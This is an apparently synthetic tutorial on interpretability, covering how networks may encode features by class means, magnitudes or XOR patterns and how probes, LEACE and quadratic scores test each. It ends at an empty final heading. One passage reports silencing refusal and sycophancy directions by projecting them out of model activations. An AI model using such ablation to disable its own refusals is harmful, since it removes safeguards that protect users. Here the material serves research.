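# How to tell whether a neural network encodes a feature by class means, by magnitude or by an XOR pattern

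## Five ways to arrange two classes of activations

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. The list that one layer produces for one input is an activation. In GPT-2-small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, each layer produces 768 numbers for every word or word fragment, so each activation is a point in a 768-dimensional space. Interpretability is the study of what information activations contain and how networks compute with them.

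A feature is a property of the input that activations may encode, such as whether a film review is positive or whether a sentence is in French. Papers define the word differently. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the geometric structure inside the network that corresponds to a concept. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) defines it as a function of the input alone, which exists whether or not any network represents it. The second definition is more useful for studying storage because it separates the property from how a network stores it. A yes-or-no feature sorts inputs into two classes, whose activations form two clouds of points. Finding out how a network stores the feature means finding out how those clouds are positioned relative to each other.

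### Means, spreads and probes

Suppose a layer with two neurons processes four film reviews. The two positive reviews produce the activations (3, 1) and (1, 3), and the two negative ones produce (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The class mean, or centroid, is the average activation of a class. It is (2, 2) for the positive reviews and (0, 0) for the negative ones.

Covariance describes how activations spread around their mean, which in a scatter plot is the width and tilt of the cloud of points. It is a matrix with each neuron's variance on the diagonal. Each off-diagonal entry is the average product of two neurons' deviations from their means. In this example, both neurons have variance 1 in both classes, but the off-diagonal entry is −1 for the positive reviews, where one neuron is high when the other is low, and +1 for the negative reviews, where the two rise and fall together.

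A projection reduces an activation to a single number, its position along a chosen direction. This number is the sum of each coordinate of the activation times the matching coordinate of the direction. For the direction (0.6, 0.8), the activation (3, 1) projects to 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6, and the other three project to 3.0, 1.4 and −1.4. A linear probe is a projection followed by a threshold, with the direction and the threshold both learned from labelled examples. A threshold of 2 sorts all four reviews correctly.

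AUROC measures how well a score separates the classes without needing a threshold. It is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half, so guessing gives 0.5. Scoring along (0.6, 0.8) gives an AUROC of 1. With the first neuron alone, the positives score 3 and 1 and the negatives score 1 and −1. Three of the four pairs are in the right order and one is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.875.

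According to *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025), a linear probe's weights for a class point roughly from the mean of all other examples towards the mean of that class. This rule of thumb is accurate when the clouds of activations are round and equally wide, and less accurate when they are stretched or tilted. When the means are equal, the rule gives no direction, and a theorem shows that no linear probe can then achieve a lower loss than a constant guess under the usual training losses.

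### Why so many methods look for a direction

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks store features as directions in activation space. Its best-known illustration predates today's language models. In some sets of word vectors, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the version that most later work cites. In that version, the activation is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where xᵢ is the strength of feature i and Wᵢ is its direction.

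Elhage and colleagues expect networks to represent features as directions, partly because of how networks are built. A typical layer takes weighted sums and then applies a simple non-linear function. A neuron whose weights form a template fires more strongly the better its input matches, so the obvious algorithms represent features as directions. The next layer can also use these features easily, since a single neuron can pick out a direction in one step but could not do so for a feature stored non-linearly. Elhage and colleagues also argue on statistical grounds that directions may let a network generalise beyond the neighbourhood of its training examples. They concede that networks could store features non-linearly across several layers, and say it is only their intuition that this is generally inefficient.

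Directions are also convenient to work with. A linear probe can find a direction from labeled activations, and a researcher can steer the model by adding a multiple of that direction to its activations. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a long learned dictionary, can look for directions without labels. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the hypothesis that features are directions the basis for steering, but warns that directions drift between layers and that magnitudes can saturate.

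Smith's *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) distinguishes the weak claim that some features are directions from the strong claim that all of them are. A great deal of evidence supports the weak claim, but no number of successful examples can establish the strong one. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 447 new papers using the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2025, up from 2 in 2022. A large share of the papers they classified assume the hypothesis to justify linear tools rather than test it, which makes exceptions easy to miss. Barez and colleagues list several exceptions and call the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

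### The five layouts

The simplest exceptions fit on a line, in a plane or on the corners of a cube. In each layout below, the two classes are equally common, and the points within each class are equally likely.

| Layout | Class 1 | Class 0 |
|---|---|---|
| A. Mean code | +2 | −2 |
| B. Magnitude code | +1 and −1 | +3 and −3 |
| C. XOR code | (+1, −1) and (−1, +1) | (+1, +1) and (−1, −1) |
| D. Disc and ring | (0, 0) | the circle of radius 2 around (0, 0) |
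| E. Three-way parity | the points (±1, ±1, ±1) whose product is negative | the points (±1, ±1, ±1) whose product is positive |

Real activations would scatter around these positions, which is why D is called disc and ring even though its class 1 is a single point. XOR is short for "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. In C, each coordinate is +1 half the time in both classes, so you can't tell the class from either coordinate alone, but you can from whether the two agree. In E, you can't tell the class even from two coordinates together, because all four sign combinations are equally frequent in both classes.

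"XOR code" describes how the activations are arranged, not what kind of property they encode. If a network computes an XOR and then represents the result along a dedicated direction, it has a mean code for that result.

"Magnitude" can also mislead, because a feature that varies in size along one axis can be encoded by class means. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah revised the definition from *Toy Models of Superposition*, which had conflated the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they behave linearly. Under the revised definition, features behave linearly if they combine by addition and a more intense feature is the same vector scaled up. Mild and strong enthusiasm at +1 and +3 on one axis would fit this definition and would be a mean code, with class means of 1 and 3. Layout B has the same two sizes, but each occurs with both signs, so the values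 cancel in the class means.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that a single flat boundary isolates a class exactly when the class's convex hull does not meet the hull of everything else. The convex hull of a set of points is the shape a rubber band takes when stretched around them. Layout A passes because its hulls are two separate points. The other four fail because their hulls meet. In B, the hull of class 0 runs from −3 to +3 and contains class 1. In C, the hulls are the two diagonals of a square, which cross in the middle. In D, the ring's hull is the whole disc, including the origin, and in E, the hulls are two interlocking tetrahedra.

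Although B, C, D and E fail the check, the best linear probe still classifies 75% of cases correctly in each, for instance by cutting one corner off the square in C. Someone who saw only that accuracy could conclude that a direction weakly encodes the feature. But AUROC is exactly 0.5, or chance level, for every projection of B, C or D, and at most about 0.56 for any projection of E.

Zhang and colleagues also consider using several boundaries together, so that a point counts as class 1 only if it lies on the right side of every boundary. The hull of class 1 then needs only to exclude the individual points of class 0, which it does in all four difficult layouts. Cuts at −2 and +2 isolate class 1 in B, two parallel lines do so in C, a small triangle around the origin does so in D, and four planes that each slice off a corner of the cube do so in E. The same method cannot isolate class 0 in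 B or D, because class 1 lies inside the hull of class 0.

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, trained sparse autoencoders on clusters of points in a plane, at different distances from the origin. In two common designs, ReLU and JumpReLU, each dictionary entry activates only on one side of a flat boundary, which in a plane is a line. The best entries reached a perfect F1 score of 1 (F1 combines false alarms and misses) for a cluster far from the origin, which a line can isolate, but never exceeded 0.5 for a closer one, which no line can isolate. A design whose entries respond to distance from a learned point scored 1 on both. These are toy data, built to expose the problem, but the failure produces no warning, because the autoencoder returns a dictionary either way.

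Linear probes can work on some curved arrangements. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, found the days of the week arranged in a circle in layer 7 of GPT-2-small. A linear probe can still pick out "Tuesday", because its point on the circle lies outside the convex hull of the other six, but a single direction doesn't capture the circle itself. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that sparse autoencoders cover such shapes with many local, partly redundant dictionary entries, so no single entry shows the geometry.

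### Represented linearly, accessible linearly

Garg and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "linear". A set of features is linearly represented if the activation f is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, one per feature. This is written f = Az, where z lists the feature values and the columns of A are the representation vectors. A feature is linearly accessible if projecting the activation onto some probe vector b gives the feature's value, up to a small error.

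A feature's probe vector need not be the same as its representation vector. Suppose the presence of a cat adds (1, 0) to the activation and happiness adds (1, 1). These vectors are not perpendicular, so projecting onto the cat vector would also pick up happiness. The probe vector (1, −1) still reads off "cat" perfectly, because its dot product with (1, 0) is 1 and its dot product with (1, 1) is 0. A feature's probe vector has to be nearly perpendicular to the other features' representation vectors.

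When a network represents more features than it has neurons, which Elhage and colleagues call superposition, some features can lack such a probe vector. Suppose feature 1 adds 1 to a single neuron, feature 2 adds 2, and at most one of them is active at a time. The neuron then takes the values 0, 1 and 2, and the representation is linear by definition. Yet feature 1 is present only at the middle value, and no single threshold separates 1 from both 0 and 2. Anyone probing for feature 1 would find a small version of layout B, centred on 1.

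Garg and colleagues calculated how many neurons a layer needs for its features to be linearly decodable. Suppose there are m features, of which at most k are active at once. With non-linear decoding, a number of neurons proportional to k log(m/k) suffices. Linear decoding needs roughly k² log m neurons, which is enough and is within a modest factor of the lower bound. For a million features with 20 active at a time, the two expressions come to about 200 and 5,500, leaving out the constants. The lower bound also holds for yes-or-no features that a probe only has to classify, even if the probe has a bias and a standard activation function. The result doesn't count against the hypothesis, since linear decoding still allows exponentially many features per neuron, but it does mean that a layer can hold linearly represented features that no linear probe will find.

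A linear probe can also succeed without a linear representation. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) points out that if a network expands its input into enough random non-linear combinations, a linear probe can read almost any smooth property from them, including properties that account for very little of the variation in the activations. Probe accuracy is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a linear representation. Garg and colleagues leave open the general question of when a feature can be linearly accessible without being linearly represented.

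### Whether the information is there, in what form, and whether the network uses it

Discussions of probes often conflate three questions: whether the information is present, meaning that some decoder, however complicated, could recover the label from the activation; in what form the layer holds it; and whether the network uses it. In all five layouts the information is completely present, and only its form differs. The coordinates can't be used to determine whether the network uses it.

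A linear probe may read a feature that the network ignores. Ravichander and colleagues (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed in a controlled synthetic setting that networks can encode information incidentally. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, records the view that a linear probe reveals features the network uses, whereas a more complex probe may infer features it does not. That view has some support, since the next layer begins with weighted sums, but incidental encoding means that a linear readout isn't enough to show use. Probe scores can also mislead about the form of the encoding. *Linear Spatial World Models* treats a large gap between linear and non-linear probes as a sign of non-linear representation, but the linear representation in the one-neuron example above would produce the same gap.

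How the two classes are arranged also depends on which feature one tests. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment by Neel Nanda and colleagues on a network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes reached only 62–75% accuracy at telling whether a stone was black or white, but 99% at telling whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Colour is an XOR of two simpler properties, because a stone is white when exactly one of two statements is true: that it belongs to the player about to move, and that black is about to move. Someone who had tested only colour might have concluded that the network stored the board non-linearly.

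Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linear representation can be tested only if it specifies the model, layer, feature and data. They also want it to specify whether it asserts formation or use. Formation means that some linear map predicts the feature from the activation with an average error below a stated tolerance. Use means that changing the stored value changes the network's output as a real change in the feature would.

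Testing whether the network uses the feature also requires the right form. In layout A, adding 4 flips the feature from class 0 to class 1. In layout B, no fixed addition works. Adding 2 moves +1 to +3, which changes its class, but it also moves −1 to +1, which does not. A researcher who steered with that vector would see behaviour change on half the class 1 inputs and might well conclude that the network barely relied on the feature.

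## Testing whether the class means differ

The two class means differ only in layout A. In B, C, D and E, both means lie at the origin. Comparing the means therefore distinguishes a mean code from the other four layouts, and it requires computing little more than two averages.

### The centroid test

We first split the labelled activations into a training part and a part held out for later. We then average the training activations in each class to get its mean, μ₁ for class 1 and μ₀ for class 0, and test the distance between the two means, ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖.

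Even when two classes have the same true mean, their sample means almost always differ, and in a wide layer the distance between them can be large. If both classes have covariance Σ and the sample holds n₁ and n₀ examples, the expected squared distance is tr(Σ) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₀), where tr(Σ) is the sum of the neurons' variances. With GPT-2-small's 768 neurons, a variance of 1 in each and 100 examples per class, this is about 15.4, so a distance of 3.9 (its square root) would not be evidence that the true means differ.

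A permutation test estimates how large a gap between the class means chance alone would produce. It reassigns the labels at random, keeping the class sizes, measures the distance again, and repeats this perhaps 999 times. The p-value is the share of all 1,000 distances, including the real one, that are at least as large as the real one. In the earlier example of four film reviews, the means (2, 2) and (0, 0) are 2.83 apart. Four reviews can be split into two pairs in only three ways, and the other two splits both give a distance of 2. The true labels therefore give the largest distance, but with only three splits the p-value can't be smaller than 1/3. Ten reviews per class would allow 92,378 splits, enough for a much smaller p-value.

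Shuffling produces too many false alarms when the rarer class is also more widely spread. Suppose layout B has 900 examples of class 1 (variance 1) and 100 of class 0 (variance 9). The true variance of the difference in means is 1/900 + 9/100, or about 0.09. Shuffling gives both groups a blended variance of 1.8, which reduces the variance of the difference to 0.02. A test designed for a 5% false alarm rate would then have a rate of about 36%, and each false alarm would misclassify a magnitude code as a mean code. Using equal numbers from each class fixes this.

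Examples that come in groups, such as several paraphrases of one sentence, need to be shuffled in groups. Jamalabadi, Alizadeh and colleagues (2018), in *Multivariate classification of neuroimaging data with nested subclasses*, used brain recordings to classify whether a person was looking at a digit or a letter, with each of the 20 symbols shown many times. Of 38 recording sessions, 16 came out significant when they shuffled single trials, compared with 11 when they kept all trials of a symbol together.

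The next step is to classify the held-out activations by the nearer training mean. Expanding the squared distances shows that x is nearer to μ₁ exactly when

(μ₁ − μ₀) · x > (‖μ₁‖² − ‖μ₀‖²) / 2.

The nearest-mean rule is therefore a linear probe whose direction is the difference of means and whose boundary runs midway between the means. For the film reviews, the direction is (2, 2) and the threshold is 4. The positive reviews score 8 and 8, and the negative ones score 4 and −4, so one negative review falls exactly on the boundary. The AUROC is still 1 because both positive reviews score higher than both negative ones. Only the threshold is badly placed, so both accuracy and AUROC are worth reporting.

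The distance test is better than accuracy for deciding whether the class means differ. *Better-than-chance classification for signal detection* reports that tests based on accuracy are less likely to detect a difference between two distributions. Accuracy then measures how well the difference in means sorts individual examples into classes.

If one class is rare, adding examples of the other class lowers the term 1/n₁ + 1/n₀ only up to a point. With 5 examples of each class, the term is 0.4. Raising the common class to 1,750 examples lowers it to about 0.2, and adding more barely changes it. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) found a similar pattern in several types of probe in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*. With 1 to 10 positive examples, using all the available negatives instead of an equal number raised the AUROC of the five best probes by 0.045 on spam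 and 0.055 on dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains were 0.000 and 0.007, respectively.

One of their probes is a variant of the nearest-mean rule that takes the cosine between the activation and each class mean, then subtracts one cosine from the other. This compares directions and ignores length. If mild and strong enthusiasm have means at (1, 0) and (3, 0), both means point the same way, so every activation scores 0 and the probe misses a difference between the means that the ordinary rule would find.

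The last step is to fit a logistic regression, a linear probe that converts its score into a probability, to the same training data. Fitting sets the probe's direction and threshold to minimise cross-entropy, the average of −log(probability given to the correct label). With balanced classes, a constant guess of 50% gives a cross-entropy of log 2, or about 0.69. Whether logistic regression can achieve a lower value on held-out data depends only on the class means.

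### What equal means rule out

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, prove that the following conditions are equivalent:

- The class means are equal.
- Every coordinate of the activation has zero covariance with the label.
- For every convex loss, no affine predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess.

An affine predictor computes a score w · x + b, as a linear probe does before it applies a threshold. A loss is convex if the loss of an average score is never more than the average of the losses. Cross-entropy and squared error are convex, but the number of mistakes is not, which causes much of the difficulty in interpreting the theorem.

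A line of algebra links the first two conditions. If p is the share of examples in class 1, the covariance between the activation and the 0-or-1 label is p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀), which is zero only if the means are equal.

To get from equal means to the third condition, take any affine predictor and look at one class at a time. Jensen's inequality, which is the definition of convexity applied to averages, gives

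average loss on class 1 ≥ L(w · μ₁ + b, 1)

average loss on class 0 ≥ L(w · μ₀ + b, 0)

where L(s, y) is the loss for giving score s to an example with label y. In other words, replacing every activation by its class mean can only lower the loss. If the means are equal, w · μ₁ + b and w · μ₀ + b are the same number, c. The right-hand sides are then the losses of a predictor that answers c every time. So every affine predictor does at least as badly as some constant, and none can beat the best constant.

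Proving the converse requires only one suitable loss, and Belrose and colleagues use cross-entropy. At the best constant guess, where all weights are zero, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is −p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀), so a small step along μ₁ − μ₀ lowers the loss unless the means are equal. Logistic regression that starts from this point therefore first moves along the difference of means and changes direction later.

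Logistic regression is therefore a useful second test. If its cross-entropy on fresh data from the same source is reliably below that of a constant guess, the class means differ, even if the nearest-mean rule does badly. If the classes have equal covariances as well as equal means, quadratic probes cannot reliably beat a constant guess on this measure either.

### What equal means leave open

The theorem concerns convex losses, but people usually report accuracy or AUROC. Accuracy can be better than chance even when the class means are equal. In layout B, class 1 is at ±1 and class 0 is at ±3, so both means are 0, yet classifying every point below 2 as class 1 gets three of the four points right. The score 2 − x gives exactly this boundary, but its average cross-entropy is 1.42, about twice that of a constant guess. Nearly all of that loss comes from the point at −3, which gets a score of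 5 in favour of the wrong class but counts as only one mistake when measuring accuracy.

AUROC can also exceed 0.5 when the class means are equal. For example, if class 1 is at 0 and class 0 has points at −1, −1 and 2, both means are 0, but the raw score ranks class 1 above two of the three class 0 points, so the AUROC is 2/3. If class 0 instead has 99 points at −1 and one at +99, the means are still equal, but the AUROC is 0.99 and a threshold at −0.5 misclassifies only one point. A linear classifier can't perfectly separate classes with equal means, because the shared mean lies in both convex hulls, but it can come arbitrarily close.

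*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a linear score can still be informative under AUROC when the class means are equal. It adds that a logistic probe fitted to its optimum on the same data would output a constant, and so have an AUROC of exactly 0.5. In the lopsided example, then, logistic regression will miss a good linear score. No such score exists in layouts B, C and D, because their symmetry gives every projection an AUROC of 0.5.

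In real data, a linear classifier can partly separate two classes even when their means are nearly equal. Jamalabadi and colleagues built an example with two classes of four clusters each, whose means almost coincided, and a linear classifier reached 70.9% accuracy. They then regrouped the eight clusters into two classes in all 18 balanced ways. The average accuracy was 71.1%, so the accuracy came from the clusters and didn't depend on the original labels.

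Nearest-mean accuracy at chance indicates that the class means coincide, or are close together compared with the spread along the line between them. It does not show that a class is scattered. If a little noise is added to layout D, class 1 becomes a compact cluster around the origin, but with enough data the nearest-mean rule still scores about 50% because the mean of the surrounding ring falls inside the cluster. In *One axis and two features*, a linear probe for a feature labelled "country" had an AUROC of 0.487, while a small non-linear network using the same activations reached 0.987.

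Means can also differ within every subgroup and cancel in the whole, which only conditioning on a second feature will reveal.

### Accuracy below chance

A nearest-mean classifier sometimes scores well below 50%. This is more often an arithmetic artifact than evidence that the classifier has found the feature with the sign reversed.

Suppose the class means match exactly in a fixed pool of data. This happens by design if the pool contains every corner of an XOR layout equally often. It also happens if someone runs LEACE, the erasure method that accompanies the theorem, on the whole pool before splitting it. Now hold out a fraction f of each class. The pool's difference in means is a weighted average of the differences in the two parts, and it is zero:

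f × D_test + (1 − f) × D_train = 0, so D_test = −((1 − f) / f) × D_train.

With an 80/20 split, the difference between the held-out class means is −4 times the difference between the training class means. The held-out classes are therefore in the opposite order from the training classes along any direction the classifier learns.

For example, both classes might consist of the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. If we hold out the 2 from class 1 and the −2 from class 0, the training means are −0.5 for class 1 and 0.5 for class 0. The held-out 2 is nearer to class 0's mean and the held-out −2 is nearer to class 1's mean, so both are misclassified. Over all 25 ways of holding out one value from each class, the average accuracy is 34%, counting each tie as half correct.

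A classifier can also score below chance when the class means are only roughly equal. *Classification Based Hypothesis Testing in Neuroscience* (Jamalabadi et al., 2016) attributes this to small samples and weak effects. A simulation in the style of that paper drew 12 examples per class from normal distributions centred on 0.1 and −0.1 and held out four from each class. In one fold, the classifier got one of the eight held-out examples right.

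Shuffling the labels does not expose the problem, because the shuffled classes no longer have matching means. The shuffled runs therefore average 50%, and the real run looks significantly worse than chance. Fresh test data does expose it, because when samples are drawn independently from populations with equal means, the difference in class means in the training data is unrelated to the difference in the test data, and accuracy averages 50%. For the same reason, one should fit an eraser on the training part only. As He and colleagues note, the means are guaranteed to match only on the data used to fit the eraser.

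Leave-one-out testing has a related fault that involves the labels instead of the activations. Removing one positive example slightly lowers the share of positives in the training set, and removing a negative one raises it. A model whose predictions are pulled towards the training average will therefore score held-out positives a little lower than held-out negatives. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, ran logistic regression on random data, where the AUROC should be 0.5, and got 0.23 on average. The effect disappeared when they gave every training set exactly the same class balance, either by stratifying the folds exactly or by dropping one training example of the class opposite to the held-out example's.

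A score below chance sometimes reflects a real pattern in the model's activations. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) reports that in LLaMA-2-13B, a language model from Meta, true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separate in one direction, and those of the form "x is smaller than y" separate in the opposite direction. A probe trained on one kind of statement can therefore fail systematically on the other. This reversal would persist with any amount of fresh data, whereas the arithmetic one would not.

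### Why the two linear methods find different directions

When the means do differ, the difference of means and logistic regression usually give different directions. The earlier example in which a cat adds (1, 0) and happiness adds (1, 1) shows why. If the two are independent, the four possible activations are equally common:

| | Sad | Happy |
|---|---|---|
| No cat | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Cat | (1, 0) | (2, 1) |

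The difference of means is (1, 0), the vector that a cat adds. It is a mediocre classifier because two of the four activations fall on the boundary. Logistic regression finds (1, −1), the probe vector from the earlier example, and classifies all four correctly. Marks and Tegmark describe the same situation for truth, where logistic regression tilts away from the truth direction to avoid interference from another feature that is not perpendicular to it.

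The correction for this is known as whitening. Let Σ be the covariance within the classes, averaged over both. Multiplying every activation by Σ^(−1/2) makes the cloud of points round, with variance 1 in all directions. Taking the difference of means in these new coordinates and translating back gives the direction

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀).

This is called linear discriminant analysis. Marks and Tegmark prove that if both classes are Gaussian (bell-shaped) with the same covariance, logistic regression also finds this direction, given unlimited data. If Σ is spherical, meaning a multiple of the identity matrix, whitening changes only the scale and all the methods give the same direction.

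The effect of the correction depends on the correlations between neurons. Suppose two neurons each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8 within each class, and the class means differ by 2 in the first neuron and not at all in the second. The difference of means is (2, 0). The whitened direction is proportional to (1, −0.8), about 39 degrees away. The second neuron carries no information about the class by itself, but it shares most of the first neuron's noise, so subtracting 0.8 times its activation raises accuracy from 84% to 95% for balanced Gaussian classes.

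If the classes have different covariances, there is no single Σ to invert. Using the average of the two is a compromise, because the ideal boundary between Gaussian classes with different covariances is curved. Logistic regression will generally find yet another direction, because it gives most weight to the examples it misclassifies or classifies with low confidence, while a mean weights every example equally. With 768 neurons and 200 examples, the estimated Σ has no inverse, so people usually add a small constant to its diagonal.

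The whitened direction is better for classifying new examples from the same source. The plain difference of means looks better for estimating the vector that the network adds, but only if the other features are independent of the label. If 75% of texts with cats are happy and 25% of texts without cats are happy, the difference of means becomes (1.5, 0.5), which mixes the cat and happiness directions. Logistic regression still finds (1, −1).

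For a yes-or-no feature, LEACE measures the feature along the whitened direction and subtracts it along the difference of means. In the independent version of the cat example, that leaves (0.5, 0) for every sad text and (1.5, 1) for every happy one, so no information about the cat remains. Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase part-of-speech information from every layer of LLaMA-7B. The model's prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, whereas erasing random directions left it at 0.69. So the model relies on something that the class means carry, although the erasure may also have removed other useful information.

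### Which direction changes behaviour

Marks and Tegmark compared difference of means with logistic regression by how much each method's direction changed a model's output. They found the directions using true and false statements about cities, then used them to shift LLaMA-2's activations on statements about Spanish vocabulary. A score of 0 means the shift had no effect, and 1 means it made the model treat false statements as true with the confidence it normally has in true ones, or the reverse. In the 13-billion-parameter model, difference of means scored 0.77 for turning false into true and 0.90 for turning true into false, while logistic regression scored 0.13 and 0.19. The two kinds of probe were about equally accurate. In the 70-billion-parameter model the gap nearly closed, with scores of 0.58 and 0.89 for difference of means and 0.55 and 0.99 for logistic regression.

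Part of the gap in the smaller model may come from differences in the length of the step taken along each direction. Each direction was scaled so that adding it raised the probe's score for the average false statement to that of the average true one. The larger the angle between a direction and the difference of means, the shorter the step this requires.

A more recent comparison tried both methods on refusal (declining a request) and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in four model families. It used each direction to detect the behaviour, to steer against it, and to silence it by projecting the direction out of the activations. Detection generally worked, with an AUROC of at least 0.91 on held-out data, and steering worked in every case, but silencing did not. The last column of the table gives the cosine between the plain difference of means and a version corrected for within-class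 spread, where 1 means the correction did not change the direction.

| Model and behaviour | Silencing with the difference of means | Silencing with logistic regression | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, refusal | worked | worked | at least 0.92 |
| Llama-3, sycophancy | worked | no effect | 1.00 |
| Gemma-2, refusal | refusals rose by 3 points | worked | 0.54 |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | failed (detection AUROC 0.49) | failed at 3 of 4 checkpoints | 0.12 |

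Neither method is better overall. The Gemma-2 result is the most surprising given the theorem, because the model kept refusing even though projecting out the difference of means makes the class means equal on the fitting data. The proposed explanation is a confound, like happiness in the cat example. If the difference of means mostly reflects another property that correlates with refusal, such as formality or sentence length, projecting it out removes that property and leaves most of the variation that drives refusals. The corrected direction was found by removing the single direction of greatest within-class spread before whitening and comparing means. Silencing with it cut refusals by 17 points, which supports this explanation.

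The experimenter turned this into a rule: use the plain difference of means if the cosine is at least 0.80 and the corrected one otherwise, then check that silencing works. Over 22 combinations of model, behaviour and checkpoint, the rule found a working direction in all 17 cases that had one and flagged the other 5. However, the experimenter chose the threshold using the same 22 cases, and any value between 0.55 and 0.92 would have sorted them identically, so the perfect score is weak evidence that the rule works for other models or behaviours. A failure to silence is also hard to interpret, because later layers may rebuild what the projection removed.

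## Squared activations and quadratic probes

Two classes with the same mean can still differ in how far their activations lie from a centre, or in how their coordinates combine. Scores that use squares and products can detect both kinds of difference. The table shows several such scores for layouts B, C and D. Each cell lists the value for class 1, then class 0. Layout B has only one coordinate, so two of its cells are empty.

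| Score | B (±1 and ±3) | C (XOR code) | D (disc and ring) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared length | 1, 9 | 2, 2 | 0, 4 |
| Square of the first coordinate | 1, 9 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 to 4 |
| Squared projection onto the diagonal | – | 0, 2 | 0, 0 to 4 |
| Squares of all coordinates, with weights a₁ and a₂ | a₁, 9a₁ | a₁ + a₂, a₁ + a₂ | 0, 4 (if both weights are 1) |
| Product of the two coordinates | – | −1, +1 | 0, −2 to +2 |

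### Lengths, distances and squares

The squared length of an activation, ‖x‖², is the sum of the squares of its coordinates. It separates the classes perfectly in B and D but carries no information about the class in C, because all four corners of the square are equally far from the origin.

Length is also a weak test when the feature affects only a few neurons out of many. Suppose every neuron has an independent Gaussian activation with standard deviation 1, except that one neuron has a standard deviation of 3 in class 0. If higher scores indicate class 0, the square of that neuron's activation has an AUROC of 0.80. The squared length has an AUROC of about 0.64 in a layer of 64 neurons and 0.55 in a layer of 768, because the other neurons add noise. *One axis and two features* shows the same loss in a 64-neuron layer of a small trained text classifier. Texts that mention a country had shorter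 activations, and length alone gave an AUROC of 0.79 when lower values were taken to indicate a mention. The squared projection onto one well-chosen axis gave 0.976.

A slightly richer test uses the squared distance from some centre c instead of from the origin. In C, the AUROC is still 0.5 wherever c is. The squared distance is ‖x‖² − 2c · x + ‖c‖², and ‖x‖² is 2 at every corner, so only the projection c · x varies, and every projection of C has an AUROC of 0.5.

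The squared projection onto one axis, (u · x)², works on C if the axis is right. If u has length 1 and makes an angle θ with the first neuron's axis, the score is 1 − sin 2θ for class 1 and 1 + sin 2θ for class 0. The two scores are equal along either neuron's axis, and they are 0 and 2 along the diagonal. In D, every axis works about equally well, but none fully separates the classes. With a horizontal axis, the points at the top and bottom of the ring project close to zero, where class 1 lies. If noise spreads class 1 by half a unit either way, about 16% of the ring projects into the same range.

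A squared-activation probe gives each neuron's square its own weight, so it doesn't require choosing an axis. It is a linear probe on the squares, so the LEACE theorem applies with squares in place of activations. The probe can therefore beat a constant guess on cross-entropy only if some neuron's average square differs between the classes. In C both squares are always 1, so the probe gives every corner the same score. Adding the unsquared activations doesn't help, since that only adds a projection to the score.

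What C requires is the cross term x₁x₂, which is −1 for class 1 and +1 for class 0. A full quadratic probe includes every such term:

s(x) = xᵀAx + wᵀx + b.

Here A is a symmetric matrix whose diagonal entries weight the squares and whose off-diagonal entries weight the products, w is the direction of an ordinary linear probe, and b sets the threshold. For C it is enough to set both off-diagonal entries of A to −½ and everything else, including w and b, to zero, which gives s(x) = −x₁x₂. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) placed this XOR pattern in a 64-dimensional space using a random affine map. Accuracy was 0.501 for a linear probe and 1.000 for a full quadratic probe.

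The quadratic form is also optimal when both classes are Gaussian, because the logarithm of the ratio of their densities is then quadratic, with A = ½(Σ₀⁻¹ − Σ₁⁻¹), and no other score separates the classes better. When the two covariances are equal, A is zero and only the linear discriminant remains.

### Why the centre matters

Shifting layout B by 5 puts class 1 at 4 and 6 and class 0 at 2 and 8. The relative positions are unchanged, but the squares are now 16 and 36 for class 1 and 4 and 64 for class 0. Class 1's squares lie between those of class 0, so no threshold on the square separates the classes, and the AUROC is exactly 0.5.

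Adding a linear term fixes this. The score 10x − x² − 20 = 5 − (x − 5)² is +4 at both class 1 points and −4 at both class 0 points. In general, (x − c)² = x² − 2cx + c², so in a probe with both terms, adjusting the weight on x can place the centre anywhere. In many dimensions, the centre is −½A⁻¹w if A is invertible.

Subtracting the overall mean before squaring would also have worked here. It is a sensible default for tests that use only squares, especially after a ReLU, whose outputs are never negative, so every active neuron has a mean above zero. But the overall mean can be the wrong centre. Suppose 10% of inputs belong to class 1 and lie at 0, while 90% of class 0 lies at +3 and the rest at −3. The overall mean is then 2.16. Class 1 is farther from it than the points at +3 but nearer than the points at −3, so no threshold on distance separates the classes.

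Centring the data helps even a probe with linear terms. Across the four points of the shifted layout, x and x² have a correlation of 0.98. The probe must find a small difference between two nearly identical inputs, and the usual penalty on large weights makes that harder.

### What a quadratic probe cannot detect

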